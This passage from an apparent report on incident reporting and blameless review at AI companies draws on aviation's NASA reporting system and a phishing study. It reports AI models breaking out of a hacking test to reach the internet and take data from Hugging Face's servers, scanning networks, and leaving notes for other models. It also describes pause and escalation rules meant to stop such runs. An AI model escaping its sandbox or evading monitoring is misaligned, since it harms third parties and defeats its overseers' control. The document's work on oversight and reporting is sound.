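4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
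5. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter, and returns the strip of the form with the name on it as proof of filing.
6. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

Reporters also get some protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed a report within 10 days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, proven incompetence or people with another violation in the past five years. A federal regulation, reproduced by NASA (2016), also bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes.

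NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million, and NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports. An AI company that copies the system should expect most reports to reveal nothing urgent.

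Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can't show how often errors happen. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports and mechanics 3%, but this doesn't mean mechanics rarely make mistakes. Reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, probably because the pandemic grounded many flights. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it isn't. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

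### What staff should report

An AI company should start with a list of things to report, written so that people in their first week would recognise them. "Report any isolation failure" doesn't help an evaluator who can't tell whether isolation has failed. A more useful list describes what someone would see:

| What an employee might see | What it could mean | When to report it |
|---|---|---|
| A test machine loads an outside web page | Model isolation has failed | At once |
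| Everyone in the company can open a folder of checkpoints | The weights are exposed, even if nobody has taken them | At once |
| A key was in public code for a minute | A stranger's program may have copied it | At once |
| A model leaves notes for other models | Several runs may be sharing ways out | At once |
| A copy of the weights is on a machine missing from the inventory | Somebody forgot to delete it | The same day |
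| An automatic check blocked a wrong setting | This is a near miss, and the next person may repeat it | The same day |
| A colleague explains that everyone skips a certain check | The check may be too slow, or may not work | The same day |

The last three are easy to leave out because nothing has gone wrong yet. But the United crew's near miss was the only warning before the crash, and both had the same cause.

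A broad definition of what to report is better than a narrow one, as long as somebody can sort the reports quickly. It takes more of reviewers' time, but newcomers don't have to judge what is serious. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) takes this approach. Under the policy, employees, interns and contractors should report a concern even if they aren't sure it amounts to misconduct.

However, that policy suits honest errors poorly, because it has one category for misconduct and another for concerns about AI safety. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) thinks the second category only partly clears up earlier confusion about what the policy covers. OpenAI lists "mishandling restricted data" as misconduct, alongside bypassing access controls and taking internal information out of the company, and doesn't say whether an accident counts. An intern who has shared the wrong folder could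 easily conclude that reporting it means confessing to misconduct. A company can avoid this by having a separate form for lapses that doesn't use the word "misconduct".

The company also has to decide whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory. If it is compulsory, junior staff can tell an annoyed colleague that they had no choice. But failing to report also becomes an offence, so someone who hesitated for a day has a new reason never to report. Compulsory reporting may not bring in near misses either, judging by Canada's laboratories, which reported about as many harmless incidents as exposures. A reasonable compromise is to make reporting compulsory for anything that may still allow access, such as an open connection, an open folder or a working key, and voluntary for the rest.

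Finally, staff need to know whom they may talk to. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argue that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what was allowed. This is one side of a dispute, but whoever is right, a written rule on which outsiders staff may consult, and about what, would remove some of the uncertainty.

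### Where reports should go

A line manager usually knows the system and can act within minutes, but may have a stake in the matter and probably writes the reporter's performance review. A separate team has neither problem, though it may need longer to understand a technical fault. The FAA's six months without a report strongly support using a separate team. Managers can still receive reports if they have to forward them to that team the same day.

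OpenAI lets staff report to their manager, the compliance team, human resources, the legal department, security investigators or an anonymous line. This helps an employee who distrusts one of them, but a newcomer has to work out which to use. OpenAI asks contractors to tell their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency, and a contractor who sees an odd line in a log can't be sure whether it is an emergency. A single address or button would be simpler, with the receiving team passing each report to the right people.

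Reports can be anonymous, so that nobody knows who sent them, or confidential, so that only a few people do. Anonymity offers more protection, especially to people who don't yet trust the company. But a report such as "one of the test networks is open" is of little use if nobody can ask which one. OpenAI's anonymous line partly solves this by letting the compliance team send questions back without learning who sent the report, though an employee who has gone home won't answer until morning.

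NASA chose confidential rather than anonymous reporting so that its analysts could telephone reporters. Confidential reporting also suits AI companies better as the normal route, with an anonymous route as a fallback. But deleting names will protect people less than it does in aviation, because thousands of pilots file reports each month, while "the evaluator who set up Tuesday's hacking test" may describe only one person. System logs also record who changed a setting. The receiving team should therefore remove dates, machine names and job titles before sharing a report more widely, and tell reporters that close colleagues may still guess who they are.

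### How well a simple button worked

The best evidence on easy reporting channels comes from the ETH Zurich study *Phishing in Organizations*. From July 2019 to October 2020, a large Swiss company gave more than 21,000 employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. Over 14,000 of these employees also received simulated phishing emails at random times, so the researchers could measure how quickly employees reacted.

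About 10% of the reports on a simulated phishing email came within five minutes of its arrival, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated from this that if criminals sent a phishing email to 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports exposed 252 large real phishing campaigns, comprising 28,830 emails.

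On average, 68% of an employee's reports were correct, or 79% if spam counted as worth reporting. The wrong reports created little work because an automatic filter dealt with most of the harmless emails, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day.

This worked because no single employee had to be reliable. Even the best group, frequent computer users, reported only 22% of the simulated emails they received. If ten such people see a problem and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 92% (1 − 0.78^10). If only two see it, the chance is 39%. An open connection in a test environment may be visible to just one or two people, so an AI company can't rely on having many potential reporters. It can improve the odds of a report by showing the whole evaluation team the network status of every test environment.

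Reporting a phishing email doesn't mean accusing a colleague or admitting a mistake. Among employees who fell for a simulated email and weren't shown a page explaining the trick, only 6% reported it immediately. Many of the others probably never noticed, so the low rate doesn't show that they were hiding something. But a reporting button alone evidently brings in few reports from the people who made the error.

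### How quickly someone should answer

OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. That is fast enough for a report about a forgotten copy of an old file, but too slow for one about a model that has gotten onto the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models first took internal data from Hugging Face's servers about three days after getting online, so a reply after two business days would have left little time to stop them.

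The company therefore needs two deadlines for replying to reports. The form can ask whether the problem might still be open. If the answer is yes or "don't know", the system should page someone on duty, who replies within minutes. Replies to other reports can wait until the next working day. An automatic receipt shows that the report arrived, but only a reply from a named person shows that somebody has read it.

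Outside deadlines also limit how long a company can take to handle a staff report. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident.

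### Who can stop the work

A quick reply achieves little if the person who replies can't stop the test. In the technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set out new rules for this. Some already applied when it published the report, while others were plans:

| Rule | Status in the report |
|---|---|
| Notify security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes after a monitor picks up worrying behaviour | In use |
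| Page staff day or night for the most severe alerts, and let them end the experiment | In use |
| Pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In use |
| End a test automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
| Define which behaviour requires escalation, and the response at each level of severity | In development |
| Name who decides on pausing, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and restarting | Promised |

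The behaviour that OpenAI expects to trigger escalation includes trying to get out of a test environment, coordinating with other models without authorisation, and getting around another company's security. The plans cover problems that employees notice as well as those that monitors detect.

The third rule is the most important because it changes what staff do when they aren't sure. On 27 June, on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert. Now they are expected to pause a test unless they can prove that the alert is false. The June alert was correct, since the model was scanning the network, but staff thought they had an innocent explanation. The same thing could happen again if "it's only the hacking test" counts as proof of a false alarm, so the rule should require staff to show that the model stayed within its limits.

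A pause also has to work technically. In September, after OpenAI had published these rules, its automatic shutdown failed and a run continued for hours after the alarm. By November, OpenAI had a system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of somebody giving the order, and halts the job automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

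It makes sense to let anyone on a test pause it, and to require a named senior person, with a deputy, to approve the restart. Some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, but if only senior staff could pause a test, a junior evaluator would have to find and persuade one of them first, perhaps at night. OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold for at least a month after July. If ignoring a real alarm leads to a halt of that length, or 720 hours, and each unnecessary pause takes two hours, pausing saves time overall as long as more than one alarm in 360 is real, even before counting the harm to others.

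That person should not be responsible for the release date, which took priority when two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring.

### How to review a lapse without blame

Once the danger is over, the company can look for causes in a blameless review, where reviewers ask what the person saw, what they believed and why the action seemed right at the time. "Why didn't you check the network?" invites an apology, so reviewers can instead ask "What led you to believe that the network was closed?" The answer may lead them to an outdated list that ten other people are still using.

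The team involved in a lapse knows the details best, but its members may share the false belief that caused it, and their manager may have approved the setup. An outsider is more likely to question the belief and the setup. NASA gets both expertise and independence by employing analysts who know aviation from experience but don't work for the reporter's airline. An AI company could ask an engineer from another team to lead the review. It should also group reports about the same event, as NASA does, so that five reports of one open connection aren't counted as five lapses.

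The reviewer shouldn't also decide on discipline. In OpenAI's misconduct process, the investigator discusses the findings with human resources and then agrees on any disciplinary action with the appropriate manager. This may be right for theft, but an engineer who knows that the interview could lead to discipline will choose their words carefully. If the reviewer finds signs of malice or recklessness, someone else should handle that part of the case under separate rules.

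Before removing the name from a report, the reviewer should record whether the reporter made the error and enough about their experience to compare new and senior staff. NASA destroys its original reports, so anything its analysts don't record is lost.

### Telling people what changed

The company should tell the reporter what it found and what it changed, or why it changed nothing. In the ETH study, employees who got positive feedback after correctly reporting a malicious email went on to report more than those who heard back only about mistaken reports. This comparison probably overstates the effect of feedback, because the second group included people who were eligible for praise but had never reported a malicious email. They may have been less active or less skilled. Thanking reporters is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

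Other staff should hear about it too. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter with excerpts from reports, and gives examples of alerts that led to repairs. In one case, pilots had trouble with the markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. An AI company could do the same with a short internal note: "Somebody reported that new test machines could reach the internet. We have changed the default, and checked the 40 machines already in use." New employees who read a few of these notes learn what a lapse looks like and that reporting one doesn't end a career.

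Some lapses also concern other companies. Irregular's open connection affected several customers, so the first to find it could have warned the others, much as United could have warned TWA. The AI industry has no equivalent of NASA's alerts. In September 2026, OpenAI started publishing cases of model misbehaviour under a new process. Any employee may flag a case, and anyone overruled on whether to publish it can appeal to senior leaders (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. But the process is for model misbehaviour, so it wouldn't cover an engineer who left weights in a public folder.

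### What a rise or fall in reports means

When the company checks after a year whether the system works, it can't rely on the number of reports alone, as with the hospital units' drug errors. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for American charter operators, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several explanations, including less winter weather, better safety and a drop in participation. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation called the fall over the whole year encouraging, but planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

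The severity of reported lapses helps show whether a rise in reports comes from more openness or more errors. If staff have become more open, most of the extra reports should be about near misses and small lapses, because serious ones were already harder to hide. If reports of serious lapses rise just as fast, staff may well be making more errors.

The second is delay. The company should separate the time from the lapse to its discovery from the time between discovery and the report. Better monitoring shortens the first, and greater trust should shorten the second. Averaging the two would hide a problem if, for example, a new scanner found faults within an hour but staff still waited a week to tell anyone.

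The third measure is the share of reports that come from the person who made the error. An increase is good evidence of trust, since people have most reason to avoid reporting their own errors. The company should look at this figure separately for new employees and contractors, if there are enough reports to do so without identifying anyone. Managers shouldn't get targets for any of the three measures, because their teams will then file reports just to meet the target.

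### Estimating how many lapses nobody found

These figures cover only the lapses that were discovered. To estimate the rest, a company can use capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 60% of the next catch has marks, they infer that the first catch contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

At an AI company, staff reports can serve as one catch and an automatic log scan, like Anthropic's search of its transcripts, as the other. Suppose staff report 20 lapses, the scan finds 30, and 12 are in both. The scan found 12 of the 20 reported lapses, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all lapses, there were 50:

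total = (20 × 30) / 12 = 50

Together, the two sources found 38 different lapses (20 + 30 − 12), so about 12 remain unseen. Because the numbers are small, chance could change this estimate a lot. A 95% confidence interval for the total runs from roughly 38 to 61, so anywhere from 0 to about 23 lapses could still be missing.

The method assumes that the scan is just as likely to find a lapse that staff missed as one that they reported. Usually it isn't, because conspicuous lapses are easier for both to find. In this example, the same counts come from 100 lapses instead of 50:

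| Type of lapse | True number | Reported by staff | Found by the scan | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 18 | 26 | 12 |
| Subtle | 60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 30 | 12 |

The estimate would still be 50, but 62 lapses would remain unseen instead of 12. The company can reduce this bias by making separate estimates for different kinds of lapse, but it would need more cases than in this example. No calculation will reveal lapses that neither source can detect, such as a researcher copying weights to a private laptop that keeps no logs, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

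The two sources can also influence each other. If the scan alerts an engineer who then files a report, that report isn't an independent find, and counting it makes the estimate too low. If four of the 12 shared lapses were reported this way, the estimate without those reports is 16 × 30 / 8, or 60. Staff may also not bother to report what they expect the scanner to catch, which makes the estimate too high. If they skip six of the 12 for that reason, the estimate is 14 × 30 / 6, or 70, although the true number hasn't changed. The company should count only reports that staff filed before they knew the scan's results, and run some scans without announcing them.

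The company also has to recognise when a report and a scan result concern the same lapse. This is harder with anonymous reports that don't name a machine or a time. Each missed match lowers the overlap between reports and scan results and makes the estimate of total lapses too high.

Despite these problems, comparing two years can help to explain a rise in reports. In both versions of the second year below, reports have doubled from 20 to 40:

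| | First year | Second year, more openness | Second year, more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Found by the scan | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| In both | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Share of the scan's finds that staff had reported | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The share in the fourth row is the most useful measure of openness. It doesn't require an estimate of the total, and it doesn't rise just because people make more errors. It can still mislead if the scan changes between the two years, for instance if a new version picks up subtle lapses that staff couldn't have noticed.

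### Planting lapses to see who reports them

A company can also plant harmless lapses, such as a public folder full of meaningless numbers labelled as model weights, and count how many of them staff report. Because the company knows how many lapses it planted, it doesn't need to estimate the total from overlapping sources. If it plants 20 and staff report eight, they report about 40% of lapses like these, though with so few tests the true figure could be from 19% to 64%.

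Planting a security lapse for staff to find tests whether they report problems they come across. It doesn't test whether they report their own mistakes, because they didn't cause the lapse. Simulated phishing does, because an employee who clicks the link has made a mistake to report.

Such tests can have unexpected effects. In the ETH study, the company showed a training page to half of the participants whenever they fell for a simulated email. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have concluded that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Similarly, an evaluator who learns that the last open connection was a drill could assume that the next one is too. Some of the Claude models made this kind of error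 when they mistook real companies for part of an exercise.

The greater harm may be to trust, though the ETH study didn't measure it. A new employee who misses a planted folder and then hears about it from a manager will reasonably feel that the company set a trap, and may be less willing to report a real mistake later. The company can limit the damage by announcing beforehand that it runs these tests, recording results only for whole teams, and explaining each test soon after it ends. It should never make a test look like a particular colleague's error, because staff who report it would be accusing someone who did nothing wrong.

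Tests also need to be rare. If a company plants one lapse a month and staff come across only two real ones a year, six out of seven lapses they find will be drills, and they will have good reason to suspect a drill each time. If it plants only two a year, half will be real. The duty team should treat every reported lapse as real until it has checked the list of planted ones, and should thank the reporter either way.

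## When a lapse should be punished

NASA can protect pilots who report their own errors partly because the protection has limits, such as an exception for crimes. An AI company that wants staff to report lapses also has to decide which ones it will punish, and tell them in advance.

### The arguments for and against

Punishing errors gives people a reason to hide them. Suppose a company takes away a $10,000 bonus from anyone who leaves a folder public, and there is a 10% chance that somebody else will discover the error. Admitting it costs the engineer $10,000, while staying silent costs $1,000 on average. To make staying silent cost more than admitting the error, the company would have to add a penalty of more than $90,000 for hiding it. If the company doesn't punish the error itself, even a small penalty for hiding it is enough.

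If the chance of discovery were 50%, the extra penalty would only have to exceed $10,000. Few people calculate like this, and some would stay silent out of embarrassment even if there were no penalty for the error. But the example shows why severe penalties for errors tend to discourage reporting where lapses are hard to detect.

Punishment also does little to prevent slips, because nobody chooses to make one. If a company dismisses an engineer who slipped because of a confusing menu, the menu can still mislead the next engineer.

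People sometimes choose to break rules. If nothing happens to staff who pass on a shared password, those who wait two days for official access lose two days of work and gain nothing, and staff will soon treat the rule as optional. Companies also have to consider malicious staff. Someone who wants to leak weights could make a folder public, let an accomplice copy it, and then report it as a mistake. In 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

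The arguments against punishment are strongest for slips and mistakes, while those for it are strongest for sabotage and reckless violations. These acts are hard to tell apart when the only witness is the person who may be punished.

### How just culture draws the line

A just culture is a policy that does not punish honest errors but does punish reckless or malicious acts. James Reason turned the idea into a series of questions in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. In simplified form, a company would ask:

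1. Did the person intend harm? If so, the case belongs with security investigators and perhaps the police.
2. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, was the rule clear, and could people follow it and still do their work?
3. Would a comparable colleague have done the same in that situation?

The third question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, a writer on human error in aviation. If several colleagues with similar training say they could easily have done the same, punishing the person who did won't make the others safer. If they say they wouldn't have, the company should first ask whether the person lacked training or experience. Reason also looks at whether someone has made similar errors before, which may mean they need more training or a different task.

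A junior employee's lapse should be judged against what others with similar experience would have done. An evaluator in their second week should be compared with other new evaluators, since an expert would probably have spotted the problem. A 2014 EU aviation regulation similarly protects front-line staff whose actions are "commensurate with their experience and training", but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

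The reviewer should describe the situation to colleagues without telling them how it ended. People who know that strangers downloaded the weights tend to think the danger was obvious. Whether anyone found the folder was largely luck, so it shouldn't affect the punishment.

One weakness of the test is that a whole team can share a bad habit. If everyone skips the network check, they will all say they would have done the same. Passing the test therefore means that punishing one person would be unfair, but the behaviour may still be unsafe. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, makes a broader objection in *Just Culture*: no clear line between honest error and recklessness exists in advance, so what matters most is who draws it. A manager who set the deadline has an interest in finding that the engineer was reckless. A company can reduce this problem by giving the decision to a small panel from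 outside the team, with at least one member who does the same kind of work.

### Three invented cases

In the first case, a new hire shares a storage folder and chooses "everyone", thinking it means everyone on the team. The folder holds a checkpoint and stays public for a weekend. The new hire intended no harm and didn't knowingly break a rule. The reviewer shows the same menu to five other recent hires, and three choose the same option. The company should close the folder, check who opened it, and change the menu, without punishing anyone.

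The answer could change if the new hire had clicked through a warning that the folder would become public. But the reviewer should find out how often that warning appears, because if staff see it 20 times a day for harmless folders, most will have stopped reading it.

In the second case, an engineer runs an experiment with a shared key, although the rules require a personal one. The engineer knew the rule, so this is a violation. But a personal key takes two days to arrive, and six of the eight people on the team use the shared one. Punishing only the engineer who got caught would be arbitrary, and the manager who tolerated the practice is more to blame. The company should make personal keys available quickly, cancel the shared key, and announce that it will punish further sharing.

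If personal keys took five minutes to get and nobody else shared a key, a formal warning would be reasonable. A heavier penalty would be justified if the key gave access to model weights and the engineer had ignored an earlier warning.

In the third and hardest case, a researcher copies a checkpoint to the wrong server, notices the next day, deletes the copy and tells nobody. The company finds out a month later from a log scan. It shouldn't punish the researcher for copying to the wrong server, which was a slip. But the researcher chose to stay silent, and the company lost a month in which it could have checked whether anyone had taken the weights.

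The substitution test gives an awkward result here, because many colleagues might admit that they would also have kept quiet, which would be a sign that the company has made people afraid. Still, if the company requires staff to report exposed weights and the researcher knew this, some penalty for the silence is fair. It should be much smaller for someone who comes forward in week three than for someone caught by the scan in week four, and much larger for someone who alters the logs.

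This is also a reason not to end all protection at a fixed deadline. If staff lose protection after three days, an engineer who hesitated until the fourth has nothing to gain by speaking up. Reducing protection gradually gives late reporters a reason to come forward. The reporting period should start when the person notices the lapse, since nobody can report an error they don't know about.

### What happened when Denmark protected reporters

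The best-known evidence that protecting staff from punishment changes reporting comes from Denmark. In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association said publicly that controllers weren't reporting incidents because they feared punishment and publicity. In 2001 parliament passed a law that made reports confidential and made it an offence to fail to report or to reveal who had reported. Staff who reported within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage and negligence due to drugs or alcohol.

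Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours after the change and 980 in the first year, up from 15 the year before. These figures come from Peter Nørbjerg, who worked at the company.

That is a 65-fold rise, which more errors can't plausibly explain. More flights can't explain it either, because air traffic fell after the attacks of September 2001. Most of the extra reports must describe the kind of event that controllers had previously kept to themselves or had no duty to report.

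It's less clear how much of the rise came from the protection. Denmark introduced protection, confidentiality and a legal duty to report at the same time, and any of them could have increased reporting. The law may also have broadened the range of events that people reported. There was no comparison group of controllers without the new rules, and a baseline of 15 makes even a small increase look large. The counts can't show whether flying became safer.

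Even so, the Danish experience is encouraging for AI companies. American pilots were willing to report to NASA but not to their regulator. In Denmark, reports went to the aviation authority, but the law limited what it could do with them. A strong enough guarantee about how reports will be used may therefore make up for a less independent recipient.

A company can't offer a guarantee that strong. It can promise not to discipline people for honest errors, but it can't protect them from prosecutors or lawsuits, and new managers may abandon the promise. Writing the promise into employment contracts would make it more credible. The promise should also cover performance reviews, contract renewals and job offers to interns, because an intern who doesn't get a permanent job after reporting a lapse has been punished, even if the company doesn't call it discipline.

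### How Anthropic and OpenAI treated individuals

Anthropic attributed its leaks of March 2026 to human error, but didn't publicly blame any individual employee. It also took a blameless approach to the incidents at Irregular. After Claude Code's source code leaked, the tool's creator, Boris Cherny, wrote that such a lapse is "never an individual's fault", according to ITPro. He said the fault lies with the process, the culture or the infrastructure, and blamed this leak on a manual release step that the company should have automated better.

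This is a good message for a new engineer to read after an accident. As a general rule, "never" goes too far, because it leaves the company no way to respond to someone who knowingly bypasses a check. Cherny was talking about an accident and probably didn't mean to excuse sabotage. But staff can't learn from either statement what Anthropic would do about a violation, which is the case where they most need to know.

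The best-known punishments of 2026 were for conduct that OpenAI says was not accidental. On 1 October it announced that it had parted with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, later wrote the open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

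According to a fuller account in The Wall Street Journal, summarised by Free Press Journal, OpenAI started looking for a leak after a September article described the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. In September the security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found that they had set messages to Greenblatt to disappear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Many people use that setting routinely for privacy, though it could also be a sign of concealment.

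The researchers deny leaking to the press or sharing confidential information outside the company. Each also gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and says the company objected, verbally, to how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues write that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with his managers.
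- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The role of outside testers is disputed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates models. OpenAI's reply to Forlini a week later did not link the dismissals to METR.

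In terms of just culture, OpenAI's dispute with Korbak and Balesni is about the second question, whether they knowingly broke a clear rule. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues reply that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, and that their contact with people outside the company was normal at the time. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the rules and the messages.

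Wang's account is the only one that describes an accident. According to the letter, an executive had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't do so, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. If that is accurate and complete, a just culture would have protected her, because IT's failure to remove the access set up her slip and she reported it at once. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed her account, and may have had other reasons.

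OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Anthropic was responding to accidents, while OpenAI was responding to what it considers deliberate misconduct, so these cases don't show that OpenAI is harsher about honest errors. OpenAI isn't known to have punished anyone for letting the Hugging Face tests continue. But junior staff who see colleagues leave without a clear explanation may not know whether the cause was an accident or misconduct. A company can keep personal details private and still tell staff which rule it believes someone broke, and confirm that it won't punish people for reporting accidents.

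Constantin reported that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI a letter dated 29 October. They asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to disclose whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They requested answers by 13 November.

### Which incidents companies must report by law

A company's own rules matter more because the law requires it to disclose very few lapses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties are due to begin in January 2027. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it sets out how companies can meet binding duties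 under the EU's AI Act.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Stolen weights | Only if someone dies or is injured, or a catastrophe follows | Closely follows California | Within 5 days, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Public folder that nobody opened | No | No | Probably not |

California also requires reports when a model escapes its developer's control and kills or injures someone, and when a single incident causes catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

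OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face didn't meet these conditions, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far smaller. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion applies only to the statute's fourth type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The regulator would still have to show both the deception and the higher risk.

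Even a reportable incident may stay secret, because the developer notifies the state and not the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished. The law has a large gap for unintentional breaches, because a company could leave its weights public for a month and lose them to a stranger without having to report it in California until someone was hurt.

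### Whom whistleblower rules protect

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

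An evaluator in their first month may qualify, but an intern who maintains storage servers probably doesn't, and contractors don't. Other California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or their managers. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, but New York's general labour law protects whistleblowers, including former employees and independent contractors.

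European rules also cover staff lower in the hierarchy. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from the companies' models. A separate EU directive protects employees, contractors, trainees and job applicants who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. The directive may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

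These rules mainly protect people who report to the authorities or inside the company. Conversations with an outside researcher, like those OpenAI investigated, don't clearly qualify for protection under SB 53, even if they concern safety. The EU directive protects public disclosure only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

Whistleblower laws don't give people immunity for their own mistakes. They may protect an evaluator from retaliation for reporting that a manager ignored an open connection, but an evaluator who reports having opened it by accident usually depends on the company's promise not to punish them. That promise needs to be in writing before the accident happens.
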